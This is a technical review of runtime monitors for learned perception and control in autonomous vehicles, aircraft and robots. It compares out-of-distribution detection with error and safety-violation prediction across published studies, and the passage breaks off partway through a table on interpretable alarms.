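Researchers distinguished detecting misclassified inputs from detecting OOD inputs early on. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested the maximum softmax probability on both tasks in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* and found that it tended to be higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified or OOD ones. The *DOCTOR* paper (2021), which presents a method for predicting a classifier's errors, describes OOD detection as an indirect way to prevent them. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric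 Perspective* (2022) redefines "in-distribution" to cover only images on which the model's prediction matches human expectations.

The newer term also has a second meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out of model scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features its prediction relies on. By that definition, an image can be in scope even if the network puts the runway in the wrong place, whereas Guérin and colleagues' definition would make that image out of scope.

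### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested how well OOD detection can substitute for error detection. They paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine unfamiliar ones. Of each nine, three contained new classes, three brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three adversarial attacks. Testing the 27 pairings on two network architectures gave 54 scenarios.

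Guérin and colleagues used the benchmark's labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector, one that rejected exactly the unfamiliar images, and counted how many of the network's errors it caught. On new classes, every alarm coincided with an error, because the network cannot correctly label a class it was not trained on. Even so, in at least half of these scenarios the detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors. On altered and adversarial images, it missed a larger share of errors, and many of its alarms were needless because the network had classified the image correctly.

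The recall depends heavily on the share of unfamiliar images in the test. Suppose a network classifies 93 percent of familiar images correctly and is tested on 100 familiar images and 100 images of new classes. It makes 7 errors on the familiar images and 100 on the new classes, so a perfect OOD detector catches 100 of the 107 errors, or 93 percent. If only one image in a hundred showed a new class, the network would make about seven errors on familiar images for each one on a new class, and the same detector's recall would be about 13 percent. Ordinary driving is probably closer to the second mix.

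Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: Mahalanobis distance, boxes around activations, softmax and energy scores, and versions of the last two that used ReAct. The results depended on whether the monitors were judged on detecting unfamiliar images or detecting errors. For example, the box monitor clearly had the highest recall of errors but did not stand out at finding unfamiliar images. A team that chose its monitor using an OOD benchmark could therefore pick one that is worse at catching errors.

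Engineers should also fit a monitor differently if it is meant to catch wrong outputs rather than unfamiliar inputs. One of the networks misclassified 127 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the monitor's boxes. Leaving misclassified images out when fitting the boxes raised the mean recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77. Precision fell slightly but statistically significantly, staying at about 0.68. Dario and colleagues fitted their runway monitor this way.

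### Specialised scores and plain softmax

The simplest score can also perform best at detecting errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared methods from four research communities that all claimed to catch a classifier's failures but tested their methods differently. They scored each method by the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds. The tests included ordinary images, corrupted images, new classes, and unseen subtypes of known classes, such as an unfamiliar kind of ape shown to a classifier that separates apes from bears.

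No specialised OOD method beat the softmax baselines across the range of tests. These methods did best on new classes that looked very different from the training images, but lost most of their advantage on similar ones. The softmax baselines generally did better on changes in appearance. With a transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the average error rate on unseen subtypes was 15.8 percent for the Mahalanobis detector and 7.0 percent for softmax. The Mahalanobis detector did slightly better, at 4.9 percent against 5.3, when house numbers were the familiar data and CIFAR-10 provided the new classes.

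Some earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax because of rounding. Jaeger and colleagues found that a transformer's probabilities were often so close to 1 that the computer stored them as exactly 1, so those images could not be ranked by confidence. On CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs overlaps with detecting wrong outputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) tested several OOD detectors with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. All of them distinguished unfamiliar images from correctly classified CIFAR-10 images much better than from misclassified ones. Some of the alarms that OOD benchmarks count as false therefore occur on images the classifier got wrong.

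Another option is to use two scores. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives optimal rejection strategies and contrasts them with existing OOD methods, which output a single uncertainty score. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a prediction only if it passes both an OOD threshold and a confidence threshold. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, counting the acceptance of a correctly classified familiar image as a success. On CIFAR-100 mixed with similar unfamiliar images, softmax alone scored 67.4 percent, and the best combination with an OOD score reached 67.7. With very different images, the figures were 57.0 and 59.2. The gain on similar images is tiny, and adding a second score could not have lowered the result, because F1 was calculated with the pair of thresholds that did best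 on the test data.

### The runway monitors

Dario and colleagues evaluated their three runway monitors by the errors they caught. Their measures are shares of all *n* test images:

- *Safety gain* is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
- *Residual hazard* is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
- *Availability cost* is the share that the model gets right and the monitor rejects.

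Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, so a monitor can only move errors from one to the other. An image counts as an error if the detector misses the runway or draws any box that doesn't match it.

The table covers the 2,212 ordinary test images. Its last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the error rate among the images the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
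|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8 percent of images and cut the residual hazard almost in half, to 10.5 percent. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have achieved most of this reduction, leaving a residual hazard of 12.0 percent. The output was wrong for 17.7 percent of the images the monitors accepted, compared with 20.2 percent of all images.

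The three monitors had a combined safety gain of 9.7 percent, while their individual gains add up to 12.7 percent. Dario and colleagues consider the monitors complementary because these figures are close. However, three monitors with the same individual recalls and statistically independent alarms would have reached 10.2 percent, so the result is not evidence that the monitors specialise in different errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems.

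For their second experiment, they made 15 corrupted copies of the test set, using five corruptions at three severity levels. They left out the ODD monitor, which doesn't use the image.

| Corruption | Model's error rate | OOD: residual hazard | OOD: availability cost | OMS: residual hazard | OMS: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, mild | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
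| Gaussian noise, severe | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Frosted blur, severe | 40.7% | 12.4% | 43.3% | 32.4% | 10.4% |
| Fog, mild | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Fog, severe | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |

The OOD monitor rejected practically every image under both mild and severe Gaussian noise, but its availability cost was 67.9 percent under mild noise and 18.4 percent under severe noise. It was lower under severe noise because the model got most of those images wrong, so the monitor rejected fewer images that the model had gotten right.

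With medium frosted blur, by contrast, the OOD monitor left a residual hazard of 32.7 percent, higher than the model's error rate on ordinary images with no monitor. The blur presumably barely changed the four image properties that the monitor measures. Adding the OMS monitor reduced the hazard only to 27.5 percent.

A model can often be right on unfamiliar inputs. In severe fog, the runway detector still handled 71 percent of images correctly, but the OOD monitor rejected about 94 percent of those correctly handled images.

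The OMS monitor did worst under severe noise, when it caught 6 percent of the model's errors and rejected 46 percent of its correct outputs. The outputs it rejected were therefore less likely to be wrong than the ones it accepted. This may be because the monitor examines the activations behind each box the detector draws. If noise makes the detector miss the runway completely, there may be no box to examine.

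### Setting a threshold for an unknown threat

Guérin and colleagues set most of their monitors' thresholds at the value that gave the best F1 score, which requires labelled errors, but an engineer has to choose a threshold before knowing what will cause the errors. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) examined how much this matters. They used the same three familiar datasets and kinds of threat, tested 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor, and judged each monitor by the errors it caught.

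For each threat, they chose the threshold on four different sets of data:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat itself
- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

They also had to decide what the threshold should optimise. F1 was a poor choice at first. If 80 percent of the tuning images are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.8, for an F1 of 0.89. In 116 of 864 runs, the chosen threshold did reject every test image. Dang and colleagues therefore balanced the numbers of errors and correct predictions before using F1, and also tried the *g-mean*,

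g = √(recall × specificity),

where specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. Rejecting everything gives a specificity of 0 and therefore a g-mean of 0.

Tuning on examples of the actual threat produced the best thresholds, and examples of other threats did not make up for their absence. When the threat was unknown, tuning on familiar images alone to optimise the g-mean gave a better g-mean on the test data than adding other threats and optimising the balanced F1. F1 did not differ significantly between the two approaches. Adding the actual threat to tuning data that already contained the eight other threats also made no significant difference. Dang and colleagues suggest that a diverse collection of threats spreads out the scores of both errors and correct predictions, so the best threshold for the collection suits no single threat.

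One advantage of error detection is that an engineer can tune an OMS monitor using the model's errors on familiar test images, without inventing unfamiliar inputs. But errors caused by a new threat may have different scores, and Dang and colleagues conclude that monitors tuned without knowing the threat can't be expected to perform as well as those tuned with that knowledge. Many published evaluations assume such knowledge, at least implicitly, when they average over all thresholds or tune on data similar to the test set.

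The usual rule of accepting 95 percent of correct predictions also did worse than optimising the g-mean, on both F1 and the g-mean itself. Both measures give considerable weight to missed errors, so an aircraft that cannot tolerate frequent needless go-arounds might still need the 95 percent rule's stricter limit on false alarms.

Li and colleagues found a similar loss when they moved their two thresholds to new data. They chose the thresholds using CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, then replaced CIFAR-10 with handwritten digits. The old thresholds gave an F1 score of 26.0 percent on the new mixture, compared with 31.9 percent for the best thresholds. The best softmax threshold fell from 0.927 to 0.371. Using both scores still worked slightly better than using softmax alone (24.4 percent) or the OOD score alone (24.9 percent).

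In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) address the related problem of setting a detector's internal parameters. They warn that hand-picked unfamiliar data may not represent what the system will encounter, and they tune the detector using only the network's training data. Their method outperformed the baselines for detectors with many parameters and roughly matched them for detectors with few.

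### Predicting missed pedestrians

Monitors can also learn from examples of the model's errors. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this for YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They ran the detector on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person. They did not count other mistakes, such as missing a small bird.

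Their monitor, KGFP, compares two descriptions of the same image. One comes from YOLOv8's internal features at three scales, and the other from DINO, a large vision model trained without human labels. Small networks turn the two descriptions into vectors e₁ and e₂ with 64 numbers each. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(x) = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖).

Training moves the vectors closer together for safe images and further apart for unsafe ones, so a low score triggers the alarm. Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5 percent of the safe images in a validation set.

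YOLOv8 found 64.3 percent of the people in 2,693 ordinary test images. It found 84.5 percent in the images that KGFP accepted, but only 65.1 to 65.5 percent in those accepted by three OOD detectors applied to YOLOv8's features. KGFP separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.929, while the OOD detectors scored between 0.525 and 0.543, close to chance. Unfamiliarity scores therefore carried almost no information about whether YOLOv8 had missed someone in these familiar images.

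The comparison favours KGFP because it learned from labelled failures, whereas the OOD detectors saw only safe images. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the same labels using only DINO's features, and it reached 69.1 percent. When they used both DINO's features and the detector's own but replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier, it reached 83.7 percent, so the angle adds less than a percentage point. Most of KGFP's advantage comes from combining failure labels with the detector's own features.

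The 84.5 percent also excludes everyone in the rejected images. The test images contained four people on average, and YOLOv8 missed more than a third of them, so a useful monitor must reject many images as well as 5 percent of the safe ones. On a crowded street, where the detector may nearly always miss someone, the alarm could sound almost continuously. Zimmermann and colleagues accept that the label may be too coarse and suggest predicting how many people the detector missed, or where they are.

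They then kept the threshold fixed and tested KGFP on COCO-O, which shows objects in six unfamiliar styles and conditions. The table gives the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found in accepted images.

| Images | No monitor | KGFP | Nearest neighbours | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (COCO) | 64.3 | 84.5 | 65.1 | 65.5 |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 67.3 |
| Cartoons | 13.2 | 19.3 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
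| Sketches | 24.9 | 29.5 | 32.7 | 34.1 |
| Handmade objects | 31.5 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Average of all six unfamiliar sets | 29.1 | 34.2 | 32.8 | 32.4 |

The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but its results average 34.2 percent on the unfamiliar ones. KGFP improves on the unmonitored detector in every row, but by only five points in bad weather, the most relevant case for a car. On sketches and handmade objects, at least one OOD detector does better than KGFP. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute this to a closer link between unfamiliarity and failure when the style is extreme.

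In the cartoons that KGFP accepted, YOLOv8 missed four out of five people. This is a problem for the idea behind KGFP's design. Zimmermann and colleagues expected images unlike either model's training data to trigger the alarm by default, because unrelated vectors in 64 dimensions are usually almost perpendicular.

### The case for rejecting the unfamiliar anyway

Both KGFP and the runway OMS monitor did worse when the images changed, which is the best argument for keeping an OOD monitor. An error detector usually takes its score from the model it is checking, so conditions that corrupt the model's output can corrupt the score too. The runway OOD monitor used only the image. It left a lower residual hazard than the OMS monitor on 14 of the 15 corrupted test sets, and the two were nearly equal on the other. It missed no errors on six of the sets.

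A correct output on an unfamiliar input is also weak evidence that the model will be correct on the next one. Engineers can estimate a model's error rate in conditions they have tested, but they may have no estimate for a kind of fog or sensor fault they have never recorded. Rejecting such inputs can be sensible even if the model would have handled most of them correctly. Dario and colleagues call this a precautionary principle.

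Their defence of the heavy rejection, that corrupted images are rare, doesn't address the 15.0 percent of ordinary images that the same monitor needlessly rejects. By comparison, if one image in a hundred had mild Gaussian noise, needlessly rejecting 67.9 percent of the noisy images would remove only 0.7 percent of all images. A looser threshold would reduce needless rejections, but might also let through more of the milder corruptions. Precaution also requires the detector to detect the change, and under medium frosted blur it mostly did not.

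OOD alarms can also help detect shifts in the data as a whole. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* recommends watching for such shifts, which can prompt engineers to retrain the model and revise the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. A lasting rise in alarms could justify an investigation even if the model was right on most of the images.

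How much caution helps in a single landing depends on the alternatives. A pilot who climbs away from one foggy runway may find clear weather at another airport. But if fog covers the whole region, a monitor like this one would reject nearly every frame of every approach, and the aircraft would need another way to land before it ran out of fuel.

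## Wrong outputs and unsafe behaviour

Even a monitor that caught every wrong output would be a poor indicator of danger, because many errors do not affect safety and a vehicle can violate a safety property while its perception works perfectly. An error's consequences depend largely on how long it lasts and where the vehicle is at the time.

### How a control loop absorbs or accumulates errors

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied a simulated light aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ. A simple controller turns the estimates p̂ and θ̂ into a turn rate:

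u = tan(−0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂).

The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second, and the safety property is that it stays within 10 metres of the centreline.

This loop corrects brief errors. If the network places the aircraft 2 metres too far right in a single image, the controller turns slightly left, then turns back after the next accurate estimate. But the aircraft settles only when the estimated offset and heading error are both zero, so if every estimate is 2 metres too far right, it ends up 2 metres left of the centreline. That is harmless on this runway, but a constant error of 10 metres would take the aircraft off it.

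Small errors add up if nothing in the loop measures their effect. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, its heading estimate is off by half a degree, and it doesn't separately measure its position in the lane. It drifts sideways by about 17 centimetres a second and is a metre off course in under six seconds. At 20 frames a second, that is more than 100 consecutive estimates, each of which would do very well in an ordinary accuracy test.

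Violations can also occur without perception errors. When Chakraborty and Bansal replaced the network with a perfect one in their analysis, the aircraft still left the runway from some starting positions near the edge because it could not turn in time. On roads, the driving policy can mishandle a hazard that perception has detected correctly. In the probabilistic model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), the policy's failure rate had by far the greatest effect on accident risk. That result depends on the chosen parameters, which make perception failures rare.

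### Which errors matter on recorded drives

In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) ran three object-detection systems on two public collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. For each vehicle that a system missed, they calculated the hardest braking the car would need to avoid it. For each detected object that did not exist, they calculated how much speed the car would lose by braking for it. Between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below their chosen thresholds for a critical error. One system, for example, missed 3,865 cars in nuScenes at some point, and 919 of these misses would have required braking at 4 metres per second squared or more.

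The calculation for phantoms shows how a mild error can become serious by lasting. If the car approaches the phantom at a relative speed Δv from a distance R and reacts after a time t, it must brake at

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv · t)).

A car travelling at 8 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, must brake at about 1.4 metres per second squared to stop before a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead, which is gentle braking. Kaul and colleagues multiply the average braking by the phantom's duration to get the total speed lost. One phantom stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds. No single frame required more than 1.6 metres per second squared, but the total speed lost was 7.2 metres per second, nearly all of the car's speed.

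Counting errors can therefore rank perception systems in the wrong order. On the nuScenes dataset, AB3DMOT produced 36,239 phantom cars and CenterPoint produced 40,172. But AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer, so its total needless braking was about 50 percent higher.

These calculations probably overstate how many errors are dangerous. Kaul and colleagues used a test that ignores lanes and road layout to select possible collisions, and about 90 percent of the critical missed cars in nuScenes were outside the car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. The drives were also recordings, so no planner could respond to an error or recover from it. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the measures to find errors worth investigating and advise against using them to certify a system.

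A low share of critical errors doesn't make a system safe, since a few may be enough to cause a serious accident. *EPSM* (2025) warns that perception systems that score well on standard metrics can still make such errors. In a collection of accident scenarios, its safety measure, which covers both object and lane detection, identified critical errors that the standard metrics missed.

### Tracing violations back to images

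Instead of starting from errors and asking which are dangerous, Chakraborty and Bansal started from violations and worked backwards. They computed the *backward reachable tube*, the set of all starting states from which the aircraft eventually leaves the runway under its vision-based controller. For a starting state x, they defined

V(x) = min over time of l(state at that time),

where l is the distance to the nearest unsafe state, counted as negative once the aircraft is off the runway. A negative or zero V means that the aircraft leaves the runway at some point.

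The calculation of V used a grid of about a million states, each combining an offset, a position along the runway and a heading. For each state, a flight simulator produced the camera image, and the network and controller computed the turn rate from it. A numerical method then combined these turn rates with the aircraft's equations of motion to find every unsafe starting state. This took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days to simulate a full run from each state.

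The results show how hard it is to judge danger from an image's appearance. From one group of starting states, the aircraft left the runway in the morning because the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline. The aircraft taxied safely when Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to mislead the network. From other starting states, the aircraft was safe in the morning but left the runway at night because the centreline was hard to make out. A detector that rejected every night image would have prevented some of these failures, but it would also have stopped the aircraft needlessly in places where darkness made it safer.

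In a follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) added cloud cover to the analysis. Overcast skies visibly changed the colours in the images but hardly affected which starting states were unsafe. Chakraborty et al. attribute this to preprocessing that averages neighbouring pixels before the image reaches the network, which removes most of the difference. They also trained a monitor on the images that led to violations, and report that it identified failures of the whole system better than monitors based on the controller's prediction error or uncertainty.

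Whether an error causes a failure also depends on the robot's position. Chakraborty and Bansal tested a wheeled robot that navigates an office by camera, and it tended to collide when it started close to furniture. Near a table corner, the robot has to follow a very precise path, so a small error that would be harmless in an open hallway can cause a collision. Failures that depend on exact positions are also easy to miss in testing. On the runway, it took an average of 145 random simulation runs to produce one failure caused by the marking.

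These studies only show where particular networks fail in a simulator, and a real runway may have other misleading features. Errors can also interact in ways that are hard to predict. *ReasonBreak* (2026) corrupted the text inputs of driving models that reason in words and let the models drive in simulation. The corrupted inputs often caused new violations. But when a car was already driving unstably, pushing it off course sometimes hid one failure while introducing another. Nobody could have predicted these outcomes from the size of the error alone.

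### The argument for judging the whole system

Sinha and colleagues conclude from cases like these that engineers should ask whether the whole robot remains competent in unfamiliar conditions, and that the accuracy of its learned model is only part of the answer. A monitor therefore has to estimate how the model's uncertainty will spread through planning and control.

Other parts of the system can also protect against the model's errors. A robot arm can compare a learned grasp with one from a classical calculation, and a drone can use sensors that its vision model does not use. A robot can also make unfamiliar inputs less likely. For example, a drone with little data on fast flight in an area can fly gently there to stay within the conditions its data covers. This makes the detector's task easier and reduces how often the system needs its fallback.

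Sinha and colleagues also note that engineers who collect data only after a system failure will learn slowly, because a system with strict reliability requirements should almost never fail, even if its learned components often make errors.

The main drawback of this approach is that monitors become harder to test. A team can measure a detector's errors with labelled images, but measuring violations requires a simulator or a vehicle. If engineers change the planner or the brakes, they may have to repeat the tests, because an error that was once harmless might now cause a collision. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that common simulators limit researchers to fairly crude changes, such as switching from day to night. They also consider provable safety virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions.

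The two approaches give similar answers when a system has no time to recover. Sinha and colleagues point out that missing an obstacle in a single image can make a collision unavoidable at high speed, so a monitor that predicts missed obstacles also predicts violations. Their answers differ when the vehicle has time and space to correct the error.

The choice also determines what researchers count as a failure. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, compared a driving model's output with what a human driver did in the same situation and treated the difference as a measure of failure. Researchers can calculate this from recordings, but it penalises safe manoeuvres that the human didn't choose. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that a single steering angle often can't be called right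 or wrong, because the best angle is usually unknown. They instead define a misbehaviour as a case where the network's outputs cause the car to break one of its requirements, for example by leaving the road.

### Unfamiliar motion in the cartpole study

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) compares unfamiliarity with safety in the cartpole benchmark, a system simple enough to measure both. A controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. At each step, it receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons. They then varied gravity, the pole's length and the pole's mass without retraining the network, and ran 100 simulations of up to 20 steps for each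 setting.

The safety property required the pole to stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for all 20 steps. The robustness value measures how close the system came to breaking it:

ρ = min over the 20 steps of min(12 − |angle|, 2.4 − |position|).

If the pole never tilts more than 5 degrees and the cart never moves more than 0.9 units, the two margins are 7 and 1.5, so ρ is 1.5. If the pole reaches 13 degrees, ρ is at most −1 and the system has violated the property.

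Lin and colleagues measured familiarity by estimating the probability density of 20-step trajectories in the training environment and calculating each new trajectory's log-likelihood under that estimate. They also recorded the reward, which is the number of steps on which the system met both limits.

The likelihood peaked only at the training settings. In many other settings it fell sharply while the robustness value stayed high, so the cart and pole moved in unfamiliar ways without getting close to a violation. The controller handled changes in the pole's mass well on average, but it tended to do worse as gravity increased and within a certain range of pole lengths. An alarm for unlikely trajectories would therefore have sounded in some settings where the controller struggled, but also in many where it did not. Lin and colleagues use this result to motivate a monitor that predicts violations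 directly.

The study shows that a learned controller can stay safe on unfamiliar inputs, but it can't show how often this happens in a car. The system has only four state variables, and the test lasts only 20 steps. In the benchmark's standard version, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the whole test would take 0.4 seconds, which leaves little time for small errors to accumulate.

The measurements have limits too. Each trajectory consists of 80 numbers, and a density estimate in so many dimensions can fall steeply after a small change, so a different detector might have reacted less. The robustness value also combines degrees with units of distance. Because the position margin can never exceed 2.4, the pole's angle affects the result only once it passes 9.6 degrees. The published values are averages over 100 runs, so a setting that looks safe overall can still include failures.

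### Alarms that come in time to help

*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested whether OOD alarms could prevent a simulated robot arm from causing accidents. The arm had learned by reinforcement learning to pick up a box and move it to a target, and succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary episodes. The researchers then ran 100 episodes with each of five changes that the arm had not met in training: they doubled the box's dimensions, made it 20 times heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the edges of the table, or made it slide at a constant speed. An episode was safety-critical if the object fell to the floor, or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

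Task failures and critical events often did not coincide. With the larger box, the arm failed in 86 episodes, but only 52 episodes were critical. With the heavier box, it succeeded in 82 episodes and 30 were critical, so it must have dropped the box and still completed the task in at least 12.

Haider and colleagues compared three detectors. One applied a nearest-neighbour method to single states. The other two scored prediction errors, one from a recurrent network that predicted several steps ahead and the other from a model called PEDM that predicted only the next state. All three did well by the usual measure, with an average AUROC of about 0.90 for telling altered episodes from ordinary ones.

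They then asked whether each alarm came early enough for a fallback to work. The fallback was to stop moving the arm. They replayed every critical episode from the same starting conditions, switching to the fallback one step before the event, then two steps before, and so on until the event no longer happened. The average warning needed ranged from about 10 steps for the unusual starting positions to 20 for the sliding box. They set each detector's threshold to accept 99 percent of ordinary states, and counted an alarm as successful only if it came before the last moment at which stopping would have prevented the event.

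The table shows the results for PEDM, which caught the most critical events in time on average.

| Change | Critical episodes out of 100 | Preventable by stopping | AUROC for detecting the change | Critical events caught in time | Harmless episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
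| Unusual starting position | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Sliding box | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

AUROC was a poor guide to whether alarms would help. PEDM detected the sliding box almost perfectly, but stopping the arm at any time could not have prevented 41 of the 68 critical events, presumably because the box would have slid off the table anyway. The heavier box was hard to detect in time because the detectors received only positions and movements, so the extra weight became apparent only once the arm tried to lift the box.

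The alarms in the last column correctly detected a change, but nothing dangerous happened in those episodes, which makes alarms about unfamiliarity hard to act on. Across all five changes, the published rates imply that PEDM warned in time of about 122 of the 198 critical events and raised alarms in about 227 of the 302 harmless episodes. By the same scoring, stopping the arm at the start of every episode would have prevented 151 events and interrupted all 302 harmless episodes. Stopping it only when PEDM raised an alarm would therefore have caused about 1.9 needless stops for each event prevented, compared with 2.0 for stopping it in every episode.

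This comparison covers only altered episodes. In a factory where such changes were rare, most episodes would be ordinary, and PEDM would let the arm work far more often than a permanent stop would. But when something had changed, PEDM's alarms did little to separate dangerous episodes from harmless ones. Haider and colleagues also calculated the alarms' effect afterwards, without letting a detector control the arm, so they established what the alarms could have prevented but not what a complete system would do.

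### When unfamiliarity did predict crashes

Stocco and colleagues obtained a more favourable result with simulated cars. Their monitor, SelfOracle, scores camera images by the reconstruction error of autoencoders and similar models. They set its threshold using normal driving, then added rain, snow and changes between day and night, none of which were in the steering networks' training data.

In 72 simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77 percent of collisions and road departures, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent in normal driving. In one example, its reconstruction error rose with the severity of the conditions. The error increased moderately in light rain, when the car strayed from the centre of the road, and crossed the alarm threshold in heavy rain at night, when the car drove off the road.

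Unfamiliarity can therefore be a useful warning when the same visible change both raises the detector's score and makes the controller fail. Heavy rain is visible in the image before the car leaves the road, whereas the robot arm's detectors received no information about the box's weight until the arm touched it. The false alarm rates also measure different things. SelfOracle's 1 percent covers only normal driving, so it excludes alarms in rain that the car would have handled safely. Those alarms are equivalent to the many that PEDM raised in altered but harmless episodes.

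### The fallback as a source of hazard

A needless alarm matters less if the fallback is harmless. Stocco and colleagues describe false alarms as uncomfortable for the driver, even if they aren't dangerous. That may be true of a warning light, but an automatic response changes how the vehicle moves. The phantom that lasted 19 seconds would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second, about twice the limit that Kaul and colleagues cite for false activation in European tests of emergency braking. Braking like this for no visible reason could cause a collision if another vehicle is following closely.

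A simple calculation shows when the fallback does more harm than good. Suppose a share p of trips would end in a violation without the monitor. The monitor has recall r and false alarm rate f per trip, the fallback succeeds with probability s when the alarm is justified, and a needless fallback causes a violation with probability h. The monitor reduces the total number of violations only if

p · r · s > (1 − p) · f · h.

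With p = 0.001, r = 0.95, f = 0.05 and a fallback that always succeeds, h must be below about 0.019. If more than one needless fallback in 53 causes a violation, the vehicle would be safer without the monitor. If the fallback works only half the time, the limit is one in 105. The calculation treats all violations as equally serious, so it would need weights if the monitor prevented fatal crashes but caused minor collisions.

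The fallback has to be safer when the danger is rarer. A team can lower h by choosing a milder response. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a drone whose object detection has become unreliable should either land or continue safely in a degraded state. But a milder response may take longer to remove the danger, in which case the alarm must come earlier.

The fallback also needs information about its surroundings. Sinha and colleagues point out that it may have to rely on redundant equipment or other sources, so the safety of the whole system is a much larger problem than one model's uncertainty. If fog has made the camera unreliable, a fallback that uses the same camera to find a place to stop may fail for the same reason.

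If the fallback hands control to a driver, s in the calculation above also depends on how quickly the driver reacts. Frequent needless warnings could lead the driver to ignore them, which would lower s.

Treating trips as separate also underestimates the harm from alarms that share a cause. If an unfamiliar condition affects a whole city, every vehicle with the same monitor may stop at about the same time. One stopped car is usually an inconvenience, but hundreds could block junctions and delay ambulances. The value of h would then depend on how many other vehicles had also stopped, and tests with one vehicle at a time would not measure it.

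## What makes an alarm interpretable with respect to safety

Whether a fallback does more good than harm depends on what is in danger and how much time is left. A pilot who gets an alarm during a landing approach can continue, climb away or switch to another source of guidance. An alarm that indicates only that the image is unusual gives the pilot no reason to prefer any of these options.

An alarm is *interpretable with respect to safety* if its recipient can tell which safety property is under threat, how likely a violation is, how soon it would happen, and which response fits. Engineers can test whether an alarm meets each of these four criteria.

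| What the alarm conveys | Test | Example for a landing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The property | A recording can show afterwards whether the system broke it | The wheels touch down within the runway's edges |
| The likelihood | Of the alarms that state a 20 percent risk, about 20 percent precede a violation if nobody intervenes | 20 percent |
| The time left | Violations occur within the stated interval, which is long enough for the fallback to work | 15 seconds |
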